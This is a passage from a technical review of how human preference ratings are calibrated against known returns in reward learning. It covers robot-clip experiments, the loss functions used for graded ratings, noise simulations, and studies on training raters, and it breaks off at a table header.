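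The researchers scored each agent by its return as a fraction of the return earned by the agent trained directly on the simulator's reward. They averaged this over ten runs:

| Stage of training | Source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test after one round | people | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | simulator's return | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Full training, steps 0–190,000 | people | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
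| | simulator's return | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full training, steps 190,000–500,000 | people | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | simulator's return | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The test after one round of feedback is the fairest comparison because the humans and the simulator labelled the same pairs. Agents trained on the human labels did better on all three tasks, although those labels matched the simulator's on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. During full training, the two groups of agents performed about equally well until the last round of feedback, at step 190,000. After that, the agents trained on human labels fell behind, especially at standing.

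The match rates underestimate how often people were right when they chose a side. In the first round, the simulator never produced a tie, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch. For example, if the crowd had rated 20% of the running pairs as ties, a match rate of 58% would mean it was right on 72.5% of the rest.

Ties may also explain why human labels worked better at first. Early clips showed mostly random movement, and Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people helped by reporting weak preferences or none. The simulator's label was equally definite whether the returns differed by a lot or by almost nothing. A tie indicates only roughly how large the difference is, so if this explanation is right, even a little information about size improved training. The researchers did not test the explanation directly, which they could have done by making the simulator report a tie whenever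 two returns were close.

A majority vote of 50 people reveals little about how accurate any one of them is. If each person independently picked the better clip 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, because individual mistakes largely cancel. When the majority still disagrees with the simulator's reward, it is more likely because people could see no difference between the clips, or because they shared a different view of which was better. The average participant gave 138 answers, enough to estimate that person's sign accuracy to within about eight percentage points, but the paper reports only the combined results.

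### Why the human-trained agents fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues think that people found it harder to choose well once the agent was close to the target behaviour. The walking results fit this explanation, since people matched the simulator less often in the last two rounds. But for standing, where the human-trained agent fell furthest behind, the match rate rose slightly towards the end, as it did for running. People also agreed with one another more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Metcalf and colleagues suggest elsewhere that this rise may mean the choices were becoming easier.

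After the first round, the agents also generated their own clips, so people and the simulator were no longer labelling the same behaviour. A small early difference between the reward models could lead the agents to explore different movements, which would change what the reward models learned from later labels. Performance diverged during the 310,000 steps after feedback ended, when no further labels could correct the reward models' mistakes about new behaviour.

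The scoring also favours the simulator's labels, because the same reward function was used to produce them and to score the final agents. If people disagreed with that function, agents trained on their labels would score lower even if the labels accurately expressed their preferences. A high score doesn't guarantee that an agent did what people asked. In the paper's example, an agent that learned to walk from human labels lifts both feet off the ground at once, which makes its gait a run.

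High agreement between people was not a reliable sign of useful labels. The researchers trained agents on 100 pairs from the first round, using those with the most agreement, those with the least, or a random selection. For walking, the scores were 0.56, 0.49 and 0.87 respectively. Random pairs also did best for standing, while high-agreement pairs did slightly better for running. Pairs with high agreement may mostly show obvious differences, leaving the reward model with few examples of subtle ones. The high- and low-agreement sets also shared 27 pairs, which weakens the contrast between them.

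### Accuracy and the size of the difference

Metcalf and colleagues do not report how agreement with the simulator changed with the difference in return. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) measured this in a smaller experiment, described in *S-EPOA*. They asked people to choose between 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, with 60 questions for each size of difference. People agreed with the simulator less often as the difference shrank. The paper shows the agreement rates only in a plot, and with 60 questions, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

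The labellers were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well and had detailed rules for choosing. In the running task for the two-legged walker, the rules put being upright first, then speed, then distance. Ordinary raters with only a short description would probably make more mistakes. Even the researchers had trouble with close pairs, so part of the difficulty seems to be perceiving the difference, which a better explanation of the reward would not fix. People who know the reward can do very well when the differences are easy to see. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), seven participants compared paths across coloured tiles while the value of each colour stayed on the screen, and their choices were close to optimal.

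Mu and colleagues also show that a common way of choosing questions makes the task harder. Many training programs fit several reward models and ask people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. If each model's estimates scatter randomly around the true returns, the predictions differ most when the two returns are nearly equal, because small errors can then reverse the predicted preference. Metcalf and colleagues chose their pairs this way, so the crowd may have seen more close pairs once the reward models had learned something from the first round. That could help explain why the match rates for standing and running dropped sharply in the second round.

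*EZCAM* (2026) compared people's preferences with an automatic score for visual appeal, rather than with a return. In the study, 37 people compared 60 pairs of still images taken from the paths of moving cameras. They often answered "similar" when the scores differed by less than 0.5. Among those who chose a side, 79% agreed with the score when the difference was between 0.5 and 1, and between 93% and 97% agreed when it was larger. These rates would be lower if they included the "similar" and "cannot judge" answers.

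Once the gap is above 1, nearly everyone prefers the same image, so how often people choose it reveals little about how much larger the gap is. The same is true of the spelling mistake and the medical advice. People in the study were not asked how much better an image was, so the results can't show whether graded ratings would reveal more.

### When the person and the reward disagree

Some apparent errors may arise because people weigh the same features differently. Muslimani and colleagues tested this indirectly with Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers judged which landing was better in 148 pairs of clips. The game's own reward matched about 81% of these choices. This figure is calculated from the paper's alignment score of 0.62, assuming no ties.

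The researchers then fitted new weights to the eight features in the game's reward, such as speed, tilt and contact with the ground. The 20 resulting reward functions matched 90% to 94% of the choices. This reduced the number of disagreements by roughly half to two-thirds, which suggests that many were not random slips. Some of the improvement could come from overfitting, since the researchers measured it on the same choices they used to fit the weights.

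However, the reward functions that agreed better with the person's choices led to worse agents. Agents trained on the game's own reward landed on the landing pad every time. Those trained on the fitted rewards did so 70% or 50% of the time, depending on the fitting method, even though landing on the pad was the person's main priority. One possible reason is that the person's choices did not determine how large the rewards should be, but the game's own reward may also be easier to learn from.

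It is hard to judge a rater by the quality of the resulting agent. In the first round of Metcalf and colleagues' study, agents were better when trained on labels that often differed from the simulator's, while in Lunar Lander a closer match to the person's choices went with worse agents. To find out whether a person's ratings are accurate, researchers have to compare them directly with returns.

### Graded comparisons without a reference return

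People have made graded comparisons of robot behaviour, but usually to show which method they prefer. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization*, ten participants used a scale from −100 to 100 to compare clips from two ways of collecting robot demonstrations. They preferred the new method in 70% of comparisons, or 80% excluding ties, which implies that about 13% of comparisons were ties.

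Every clip in that study showed a successful attempt. If the reference return had counted only success, the correct rating for every pair would have been zero, and 87% of the answers would have been wrong. But the participants had been told to consider stability, safety and other qualities, so their ratings may have been sensible. Judging those ratings would require a return that included the same qualities, and the study did not have one.

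Graded comparisons of text provide a little evidence that the stated strength of a preference is informative. Kaufmann and colleagues found that annotators' own reports of how strongly they preferred an answer helped in training reward models, but less than the amount of agreement between annotators did. One possible reason is that annotators use the words for strength differently, while a vote count doesn't depend on anyone's personal scale. The result doesn't show that either measure matches the size of the true differences between answers, since those were unknown. Graded answers can also be unstable, particularly when the stated preference is weak, as in the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

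### What each study measured

The table lists the main studies by how strong a form of calibration each provides evidence about. None of them tests whether a person's ratings are proportional to differences in return.

| Study | What people judged | Reference | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharyal and colleagues | single robot clips, on scales people chose themselves | simulator's return | order of single clips, and whether people share a common scale |
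| Metcalf and colleagues | pairs of walker clips, plain choices with ties | simulator's return | right direction, for a crowd's majority |
| Mu and colleagues | pairs of robot clips, plain choices | simulator's return | right direction at different sizes of difference |
| Muslimani and colleagues | pairs of Lunar Lander clips, plain choices | the game's own reward | right direction, for one person |
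| Knox and colleagues | pairs of driving segments, plain choices | a reward taught to participants | right direction, and which kind of return people follow |
| *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* | pairs of paths over coloured tiles, plain choices | a reward shown on the screen | right direction |
| *EZCAM* | pairs of still images, plain choices with ties | an automatic score for visual appeal | right direction at different sizes of difference, outside reinforcement learning |
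| *Pref-GUIDE* | live behaviour in three games | none | consistency only |
| Wilde and colleagues | pairs of robot paths, on a slider | none | consistency only |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | pairs of text answers, with stated strength | none | whether stated strength helps training, which is only a hint about the order of sizes |

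## How miscalibrated ratings change the learned reward

Most of what is known about how miscalibration affects a learned reward comes from calculation and simulation, because nobody has measured people's response functions against known returns. How much it distorts the reward depends on how the training program uses the rating, so a rater can be ideal for one training method and badly miscalibrated for another.

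### Three ways to train on a rating

Let r be a rating on a slider from −10 to +10, and let d be the difference in return that the reward model currently assigns to the pair. With β set to 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the first segment a probability P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) of being preferred. A program can then use r in three ways:

| Use of the rating | Loss for one pair | What it assumes about the average rating |
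|---|---|---|
| soft label | −[p log P + (1 − p) log(1 − P)], where p is the rating converted to a probability | it matches the probability of preferring the first segment |
| required margin | log(1 + exp(m − d)), where the first segment is the preferred one and m grows with the rating | the true difference is at least m |
| regression target | (d − r)² | it is proportional to the true difference |

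A soft label replaces the 1 or 0 in the usual cross-entropy loss with a number in between. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) assume that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that would prefer the first answer. If 80% would, annotators who can only answer 0, 0.5 or 1 can satisfy the assumption by answering 0.5 four times in ten and 1 the other six times. They prove that, under this assumption, finer labels reduce the error caused by limited data. They also suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree, but an annotator who followed that advice would be reporting how many people prefer the answer rather than how much better it is.

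Margins came into use with the language model Llama 2. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), two answers scored 5 and 2 produce a margin of 3. According to the textbook, the developers of Llama 3 dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as they scaled up. A margin acts as a floor for d, the difference between the scores the reward model gives the two answers. *APLOT* (2025) shows that training pushes these scores apart strongly while d is below the margin and more and more weakly once d is above it. With a margin of 3, the strength of the push is 0.95 when d is 0, 0.5 when d is 3 and 0.05 when d is 6. The loss for that pair doesn't stop d from growing far beyond the rated difference, so a rater who exaggerates a difference does more damage than one who understates it.

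Some developers use the rating as a weight on the loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme with weights of 1, 3 and 10 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". A weight of 10 has the same effect as including the pair ten times, so when the model can't fit two pairs at once, training favors the one with the larger weight. The weight doesn't require the reward difference to be ten times as large.

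Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods on their chatbot data. They tested each reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to give the better answer a higher reward. The models trained with plain choices and with margins both scored 91.5, the one trained with weights scored 92.7, and the one trained by regression on the helpfulness scores of single answers scored 93.0. RewardBench only tests which answer gets the higher reward, so these results can't show which method best learned how much better one answer is than another.

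Developers are guessing at the response function when they assign numbers to verbal labels, and their guesses differ. Margins of 1, 2 and 3 make the strongest label worth three times the weakest. The probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95 mentioned earlier correspond to reward differences of 0.62 and 2.94, so the strongest label is worth nearly five times the weakest.

### What soft labels do to a proportional rating

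Those reward differences come from a short calculation, which also shows why a well-calibrated rater can be wrong for soft labels. Divide the rating by 10 to get a number ψ between −1 and 1, and convert it to the probability p = (1 + ψ)/2. A rating of zero becomes 50%, and +10 becomes 100%. The slope of the loss with respect to d is P − p, so the loss is smallest when P equals p. Solving for d gives

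d = log(p / (1 − p)) = log((1 + ψ) / (1 − ψ)) = 2 · artanh(ψ)

where artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is nearly a straight line around zero and climbs to infinity as ψ approaches 1.

Suppose a rater's ratings are exactly proportional to the true difference in return, with ψ = ΔG/10. A true difference of 5 gets a rating of +5, which becomes a probability of 75% and a learned difference of 1.10. A true difference of 9 becomes a probability of 95% and a learned difference of 2.94. The learned difference is therefore 2.7 times as large, although the true difference is only 1.8 times as large. A true difference of 10 becomes a probability of 100%, which no finite reward difference can match.

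The model learns the true differences only if the rater follows the curve ψ = tanh(ΔG/2). On the slider, that means answering 4.6 for a difference of 1, 7.6 for 2, 9.6 for 4 and 9.99 for 8. Rounded to whole numbers, these are 5, 8, 10 and 10, the same ratings rater B gave in the earlier comparison of four raters. By raw error, B was the worst of the four and rater A was perfect.

| True difference | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
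|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from A by regression | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Learned from A by soft labels | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Learned from B by regression | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Learned from B by soft labels | 1.10 | 2.20 | no limit | no limit |

With soft labels, the model learns B's two smaller differences almost perfectly, and the other two are distorted only because their ratings are rounded to the end of the slider. So researchers need to name the loss when they call a rater well calibrated for training. The distortion is small for a proportional rater who stays near the middle of the slider, since ratings of 1 and 2 give learned differences in a ratio of 2.02, close to the true ratio of 2. The distortion also depends on the unit of return, because the calculation fixes β at 1.

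### How a wrong size changes a decision

Suppose three outcomes have true returns of 0, 5 and 12. An agent can take the 5 for certain or flip a coin between the 0 and the 12. The flip is better because its average return is 6. A rater compares each outcome with the worst one and rates the middle outcome +5, but saturates at +8 for the best. A model trained by regression on these ratings learns returns of 0, 5 and 8. The flip now appears to return 4 on average, so the agent takes the certain 5. The reward model would still score perfectly on a test of sign accuracy, because it puts every pair in the right order.

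Soft labels can cause the opposite mistake even when a rater's ratings are exactly proportional to differences in return. Suppose the true returns are 0, 5 and 9. A coin flip between 0 and 9 is worth 4.5 on average, so the certain 5 is better. But if the worst outcome's learned return is set to 0, the other two are 1.10 and 2.94. The flip then appears to be worth 1.47, which is more than 1.10, so the agent wrongly chooses the flip.

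Both mistakes depend on which pairs the rater saw. In the first example, the best and middle outcomes differ by 7, which this rater can still report accurately. Adding that comparison makes the three ratings inconsistent, and the returns that fit them best are 0, 3.7 and 9.3. The flip is then worth 4.7, so it correctly ranks above the certain outcome. In the second example, adding the same comparison changes the learned returns to 0, 1.3 and 2.3, and the certain outcome ranks above the flip. Because a reward model gives each outcome a single score, comparisons between neighbouring outcomes can correct some of the error even if the rater doesn't change.

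### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A constant stretch, where a rater multiplies every difference by the same number, is the least harmful error. With regression, it multiplies every learned reward by that number, and the best policy stays the same. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions for a language model always rank models in the same order only if one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant that can differ between prompts. A stretch can still matter in two cases. With soft labels, it moves ratings to a different part of the curve. If the proportional rater above used only half the slider, the ratio between the two learned differences would fall from 2.7 to 1.9, closer to the true ratio. A stretch also matters when developers subtract a penalty from the reward if a language model strays too far from its original behaviour, as they often do. Doubling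 every reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty.

Pooling raters who use different scales can change which policy is best under the learned reward. Chloe's ratings, in the earlier example, were half the size of Dev's. If Chloe judges all the pairs that differ by a parcel and Dev judges all those that differ by a pothole, the model learns 2.5 for a parcel and −0.5 for a pothole. This makes a parcel worth five potholes instead of the correct ten. The agent therefore avoids a road with one parcel and eight potholes, although taking it would gain two points. If the researchers had assigned pairs at random, the average ratings would have been 3.75 and −0.375, which preserves the correct ratio. Random assignment doesn't help when raters want different things, because the person who uses bigger numbers has more influence.

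Side bias mostly cancels if the program randomizes which segment comes first, since a reward model that scores segments one at a time cannot represent position. Near the end of the slider, it cancels only partly. A rater who should answer +9 but favours the first position by two points will answer +10, the maximum, in one order and +7 in the other, an average of 8.5. Without randomization, the bias becomes part of the reward. Suppose a new driving policy always appears first, and raters favour that side by one slider point, or two points of return. The model will then overestimate the return of every segment from the new policy by the equivalent of two avoided potholes. Models that read both answers together can learn the bias directly. When Wang and colleagues trained such a model to explain which answer was better, adding a copy of each pair in the opposite order raised its score from 86.8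 to 88.1.

Random noise makes the learned differences less precise but does not change their average in the middle of the slider. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the average of 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.35. At the end of the slider, noise also causes saturation, because a rater whose correct answer is +10 can only err downwards. Ratings of such a pair would average about 8.6, while ratings of a pair that should get +5 would average about 4.9. Collecting more ratings would make the 8.6 more precise but would not bring it closer to 10.

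The most serious rating errors are tied to something visible in the segments. Suppose raters mark a vehicle down by 4 points of return whenever it brakes hard, because it looks alarming, although the reference reward attaches no penalty to braking. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 7 points, 100 suitable comparisons would estimate the effect of braking with a standard error of 0.7, and 10,000 would reduce that to 0.07. But the estimate would converge to −4 instead of 0. Training the reward model wouldn't correct this error, because braking does predict the ratings. An agent trained on the learned reward would give up almost 4 points of true return to avoid braking hard once, for example by hitting three potholes. Adding raters who share the same reaction won't help, and neither will rescaling the ratings.

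### Noise in six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested how much noise matters when an agent actually trains on the learned reward. They used ten simulated environments: six robot bodies learning to move, a robot-arm task and three driving tasks. In each, they generated six kinds of feedback from the true reward or from expert agents:

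- ratings of single segments from 1 to 10
- plain comparisons of two segments
- demonstrations of expert behaviour
- corrections, which pair a segment with an expert's better version
- scores for groups of similar moments, which they call descriptions
- comparisons between two such groups

Each dataset held 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups. The program produced ratings by dividing the range of returns into ten equal intervals, so a noise-free simulated rater was proportional apart from rounding. The reward model learned from these ratings by regression and from plain comparisons with the usual cross-entropy loss.

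Metz and colleagues then added noise to the ratings and comparisons. They drew each rating from a normal distribution centred on the correct rating and restricted to the scale. Its standard deviation was ten times a noise level, which they set to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 when they plotted the reward models' errors. For comparisons, they added noise to the returns and reversed the preference if the order changed, which mostly affected close pairs. They estimate that, because the rating distribution stops at the ends of the scale, it disturbs ratings only about as much as ordinary noise with a quarter of the standard deviation, which is about 1.9 rating points at the highest of the four levels.

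As the noise increased, the reward models became less accurate, and their correlation with the true reward fell more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. But the agents often performed about as well as before, and moderate noise sometimes improved their performance, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise may make the model rely less on nearly equal pairs, and so work like label smoothing, a technique that stops a model from becoming too certain.

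The way the noise was generated may also explain the results for ratings. At a noise level of 0.5, a segment that deserves 10 would get an average rating of about 6.6 and one that deserves 1 would get about 4.4, with the averages for other segments almost on a straight line between them. Much of the distortion therefore compresses the scale evenly, which has little effect on which policy is best.

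The apparent improvements could also be chance, since each noise level had only three runs. The paper presents these results in plots without a table, and its descriptions sometimes conflict. For example, the main text describes HalfCheetah, a running robot, as more susceptible to noise, while the appendix lists it among the more robust environments. Noise was most clearly harmful in Swimmer.

A reward model's accuracy was also a poor guide to how well the agent did. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the learned reward correlated strongly with the true one, but the agent performed badly. The correlation was weaker in Humanoid, but the agent came close to expert level.

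Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback, none of them a graded comparison, with noise that was unrelated to visible features, so the simulations leave out the most damaging kind of error. They acknowledge that real feedback may contain other biases and call for studies that fit the noise to measurements of people.

### Strong preferences and selected pairs

Soft labels are fragile near the ends of the slider. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied what happens when a Bradley–Terry model has learned two preferences and has to predict a third. Suppose people prefer option 1 to option 2 with a probability of 99%, and option 2 to option 3 with a probability of only 2%. Now suppose that two training runs learn the first probability slightly differently, as 99.99% and 98.01%. By the model's own formula,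 they will predict that people prefer option 1 to option 3 with probabilities of 99.5% and 50%. (The paper gives the first figure as 96%, which seems to be a slip in the arithmetic.)

The learned return of option 1 exceeds that of option 2 by 9.2 points in one run and 3.9 in the other. On a slider from −10 to +10, these differences correspond to soft labels of 9.998 and 9.6. A rater who moved the marker from one label to the other, a distance of less than half a point, would therefore change the learned difference by more than five points of return. Regression avoids this problem because a change of 0.4 in the rating changes the target by 0.4.

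Xu and Kankanhalli checked whether this also happens in a trained language model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preferences without a separate reward model. The training data asked whether the model prefers dogs, cats or birds. The preferred answers favoured the first animal over the second 99% of the time, while the rate at which they favoured the second over the third varied from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. The data never compared the first animal with the third. A fairly small change in the data could swing the trained model's preference between those two from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Some of the large swings occurred where the theory did not predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli attribute to the model's existing biases and difficulties in training. They conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or weaken the strongest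 preferences. They consider fragility more acceptable in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow area.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) recommend training mainly on pairs with large differences. Most pairs have a single label, so the loss treats a 60% preference as if it were 100%. They derive a formula for the resulting error and conclude that it is smaller when preferences are strong and similar in strength. The argument is incomplete because the formula also contains the average squared difference in reward, which increases when researchers select pairs with large differences.

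Their experiments give better support. They trained a reward model on human choices between chatbot answers and used it to estimate the difference within each pair. They then trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest estimated differences, used it to train language models, and had GPT-4 compare those models' answers with the ones people had preferred. The table shows win rates in percent. For each of the two kinds of subset, it shows the best result among several sizes.

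| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 (keeping 40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 (keeping 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 (keeping 50%) |

Part of the gain may come from removing wrong labels. When GPT-4 judged a sample of pairs again, it agreed with the original label for 83% of the fifth with the largest differences, and for fewer than half of the fifth with the smallest. Lin and colleagues also found that selection made reward models more confident without making them more accurate on test pairs. Performance generally fell when they kept less than about half of the data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that when a reward model was trained on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, its training loss fell quickly while its loss on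 other data rose, a sign of overfitting. A combination of soft labels and margins worked best on those pairs.

These results concern choices, and a model estimated the differences, so they don't justify discarding small graded ratings. A rating of +0.5 for the pothole pair is accurate and useful. A program that kept only the pairs with large differences could discard every pair that shows how much a pothole lowers the return.

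### When miscalibration does no harm

As Kaufmann and colleagues note, errors of size don't matter if the agent only has to choose between complete outcomes that are certain. They also don't matter if the program uses only the sign of each rating, but it then loses the information that graded ratings were meant to add. In other cases, an error is harmless if it is too small to reverse a decision. In the coin-flip example with a certain 5, the agent would still choose correctly if the model learned any value above 10 for the best outcome, whose true value is 12. An agent that often faces close decisions needs more accurate ratings than one whose best option is usually much better than the others.

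Whitfill and Slocum provide some evidence that people's numerical ratings are good enough to improve choices between models. They took pairs of language models that differed on only three prompts, and asked experienced labelers how much they would pay for the better answer to each prompt and which model they preferred overall. A method that used the stated amounts as regression targets favoured the labeler's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the regression method favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Because the labelers supplied both the amounts and the overall preference, the study tests whether their amounts were consistent with their own priorities, not whether they matched a known return.

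When the same researchers used a reward model to calculate ratings free of human error, regression produced a language model with 50% more average reward than DPO did. They also trained a model on the amounts labelers said they would pay, although no money changed hands. This model favoured the preferred answer in 51.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 51.1% for DPO. Weighting each pair by the stated amount raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The model did worse than DPO on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 55.6% compared with 66.7%.

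## Training raters and changing the question they are asked

Researchers can prepare raters before they start or ask them a clearer question, instead of correcting ratings afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried both in the five experiments reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, to see whether they could get people to judge by a chosen standard, such as partial return or regret. Participants learned the rewards of a grid game, usually the delivery game that Knox and colleagues had used before, and then chose between the two short segments in each pair. They did not give graded ratings, so any conclusion about such ratings from these experiments is an inference.

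### How the researchers scored conformity

The researchers measured how closely a group followed a standard by putting the taught rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula, with either partial return or regret as the quantity people judge. They set the rationality coefficient, β, by multiplying the rewards by each constant on a fixed list and keeping the constant that gave the group's choices the lowest cross-entropy loss.

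Rescaling is reasonable for plain choices, but the resulting score contains almost no information about how well people judge the size of a difference in return. People who always picked the better segment would score almost perfectly with a large scaling constant, even if they would have rated every pair +9 on a slider.

The researchers also counted how many choices matched those of someone who followed the standard without error. They then learned rewards from subsets of each group's choices and checked how often the resulting policy was near-optimal, meaning that it scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible. They judged the policy results from plots, without a statistical test.

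| Experiment | Standard | Matching choices, control group | Matching choices, influenced group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | better |
| | regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | better |
| Teaching the calculation | partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | worse |
| | regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | better |
| Teaching, then a new game | partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | better |
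| | regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | better |
| Changing the question | partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | better |
| | regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | better |
| Changing the question, with chance events | change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | better |
| | regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | mixed |

### Showing people the figures

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. The researchers asked everyone which segment showed better behaviour, without telling them to use the figures. Both displays had large effects (p < 0.01), but about a quarter of the choices still went against the displayed number. Volunteers in Cao and colleagues' window-opening study also sometimes preferred the segment with the lower displayed return.

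People running a real project can't display these figures, because they don't know the reward they are trying to learn. The experiment is mainly useful for showing how far people will move towards a standard when the calculation is done for them.

The learned rewards also improved, but the groups had judged different mixes of pairs. The data for this comparison included a second round, in which one segment of every pair ended early. Such pairs are especially useful to a learner that assumes partial return, and they made up 46% of the data from people who saw partial returns but only 21% of the control group's.

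### Teaching people to calculate

The second experiment used a lesson instead of the display. Three groups of ten people judged the same 500 pairs, with each person judging 50. One group learned to calculate partial return, called the "score so far" in the lesson. Another learned to add the most the van could still earn to that score, giving the "biggest possible final score". Because both segments in a pair started in the same place, the one with the higher possible final score also had the lower regret.

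Participants in both groups worked out these figures for a few segments and received feedback. They then judged six pairs without guidance, studied a detailed example, and judged six more with an explanation after each answer. After a warning about tempting mistakes, such as choosing a path only because its future looked promising, they practised on the last six pairs. The main question also changed to ask directly which path had the higher figure.

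Both groups followed the standard they had learned significantly more often (p < 0.01), but the gain was much larger for partial return. The regret group had less room to improve because the control group already followed regret in 69% of choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that if the lessons had simply helped people remember the rewards, the fit to both standards should have improved. Instead, people who learned partial return fitted regret worse than the control group did. Better understanding may still explain part of the regret result. The researchers removed 9 of 19 recruits in the control group, 9 of 19 in the partial-return group and 1 of 11 in the regret group because they failed a quiz or preferred hitting a sheep. If the regret lesson helped weaker participants pass, the comparison understates its benefit, because the control group contains only the more successful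 half of its recruits.

The lesson in partial return made people's preferences conform better to partial return but produced worse learned rewards. The likely reason is the problem described earlier, that adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference in return between two segments of the same length. Only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a segment that ended early. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs, labelled by formula, in which one van reached the destination early, near-optimal driving became more common for all three groups.

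Graded ratings wouldn't remove this problem, so anyone who trains raters to use partial return also has to show them segments of different lengths.

### Carrying the lesson into a new game

Raters in a real project can only practise on a task whose rewards somebody knows, and must then judge a different task. The third experiment imitated this. Thirty new participants, again in three groups of ten, took the same lessons in the delivery game and then learned a space game with different rewards. Players lost 5 points for an ordinary move, for example, and 15 for a move through an asteroid field.

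The lesson in partial return carried over to the second game (p < 0.01), but the lesson in regret had no measurable effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game was too tiring. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated the difficulty of focusing at 2.4 and the partial-return group rated it at 1.2. The regret group also rated its skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. The difficulty of the calculation seems a better explanation than tiredness, since 2.4 is still close to "very easy". The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead, but they have not tried this.

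The regret group's choices were no closer to regret than the control group's, but they produced better learned rewards. The conformity score may not capture something that helps the learner, or the difference may be due to chance. The participants also learned the new game's rewards before judging it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training carries over to tasks where people apply their own values.

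### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes no training time. In the fourth experiment, nine people in each group answered one of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret)

The partial-return question raised the share of matching choices by about ten percentage points (p = 0.016), roughly half the gain from the lesson. The regret question made no significant difference to that share. Learned rewards improved with both questions.

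The fifth experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random other tunnel, so that a good decision could end badly. Each group of ten people answered one question: the control question, the regret question, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The last was meant to make people judge by the change in expected return. Neither the regret question nor the "start with" question significantly moved people towards its intended standard. The "start with" question did shift choices significantly, but towards regret. Researchers therefore need to test a wording before relying on it, even when its meaning seems obvious.

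All these significance tests treat each choice as a separate observation, although in the last four experiments each group had only nine or ten people. One person who misunderstood a lesson could shift 50 answers. The gains of over 20 points from teaching partial return are probably real, but the effect of rewording the question is less certain.

### Helping people notice more and stay consistent

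Raters can miss things even when they know what to look for. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface for people comparing videos of a robot arm that moves cans between tables. It has buttons that replay important moments, such as collisions, and charts that show when a clip is unusual in some respect. It shows very different pairs first, so that people see the range of behaviour early. About every ten pairs, it repeats an earlier one. The rater then sees a message praising their care if the two answers match, or suggesting a break if they don't.

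The researchers compared this interface with a plain one, giving each to 21 people. Everyone judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeats | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
| Labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | 0.002 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Confidence in answers (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
| Boredom (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | 0.04 |

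The gain is one more matching answer in every ten repeats, for 39% more time. It may come partly from easier repeats, because the interface showed the most distinct pairs first and drew the repeats from pairs already shown. Lyu and colleagues did not test the components separately or train a reward model, and the task had no reference return. People might have become more consistent by relying on whatever the charts highlighted.

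The interviews are more directly relevant to calibration. Of the 21 people who used the plain interface, 14 said they had overlooked contact force and 8 said they had overlooked the angle of the can. Showing raters the same pair twice would not reveal such an oversight. Asking how confident they were would not reveal it either, since the two groups were about equally confident.

### A practice session for graded ratings

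These studies suggest a practice session for people who will rate how much better one segment is than another. Nobody seems to have tested any part of it on graded ratings.

| Step | Closest existing test |
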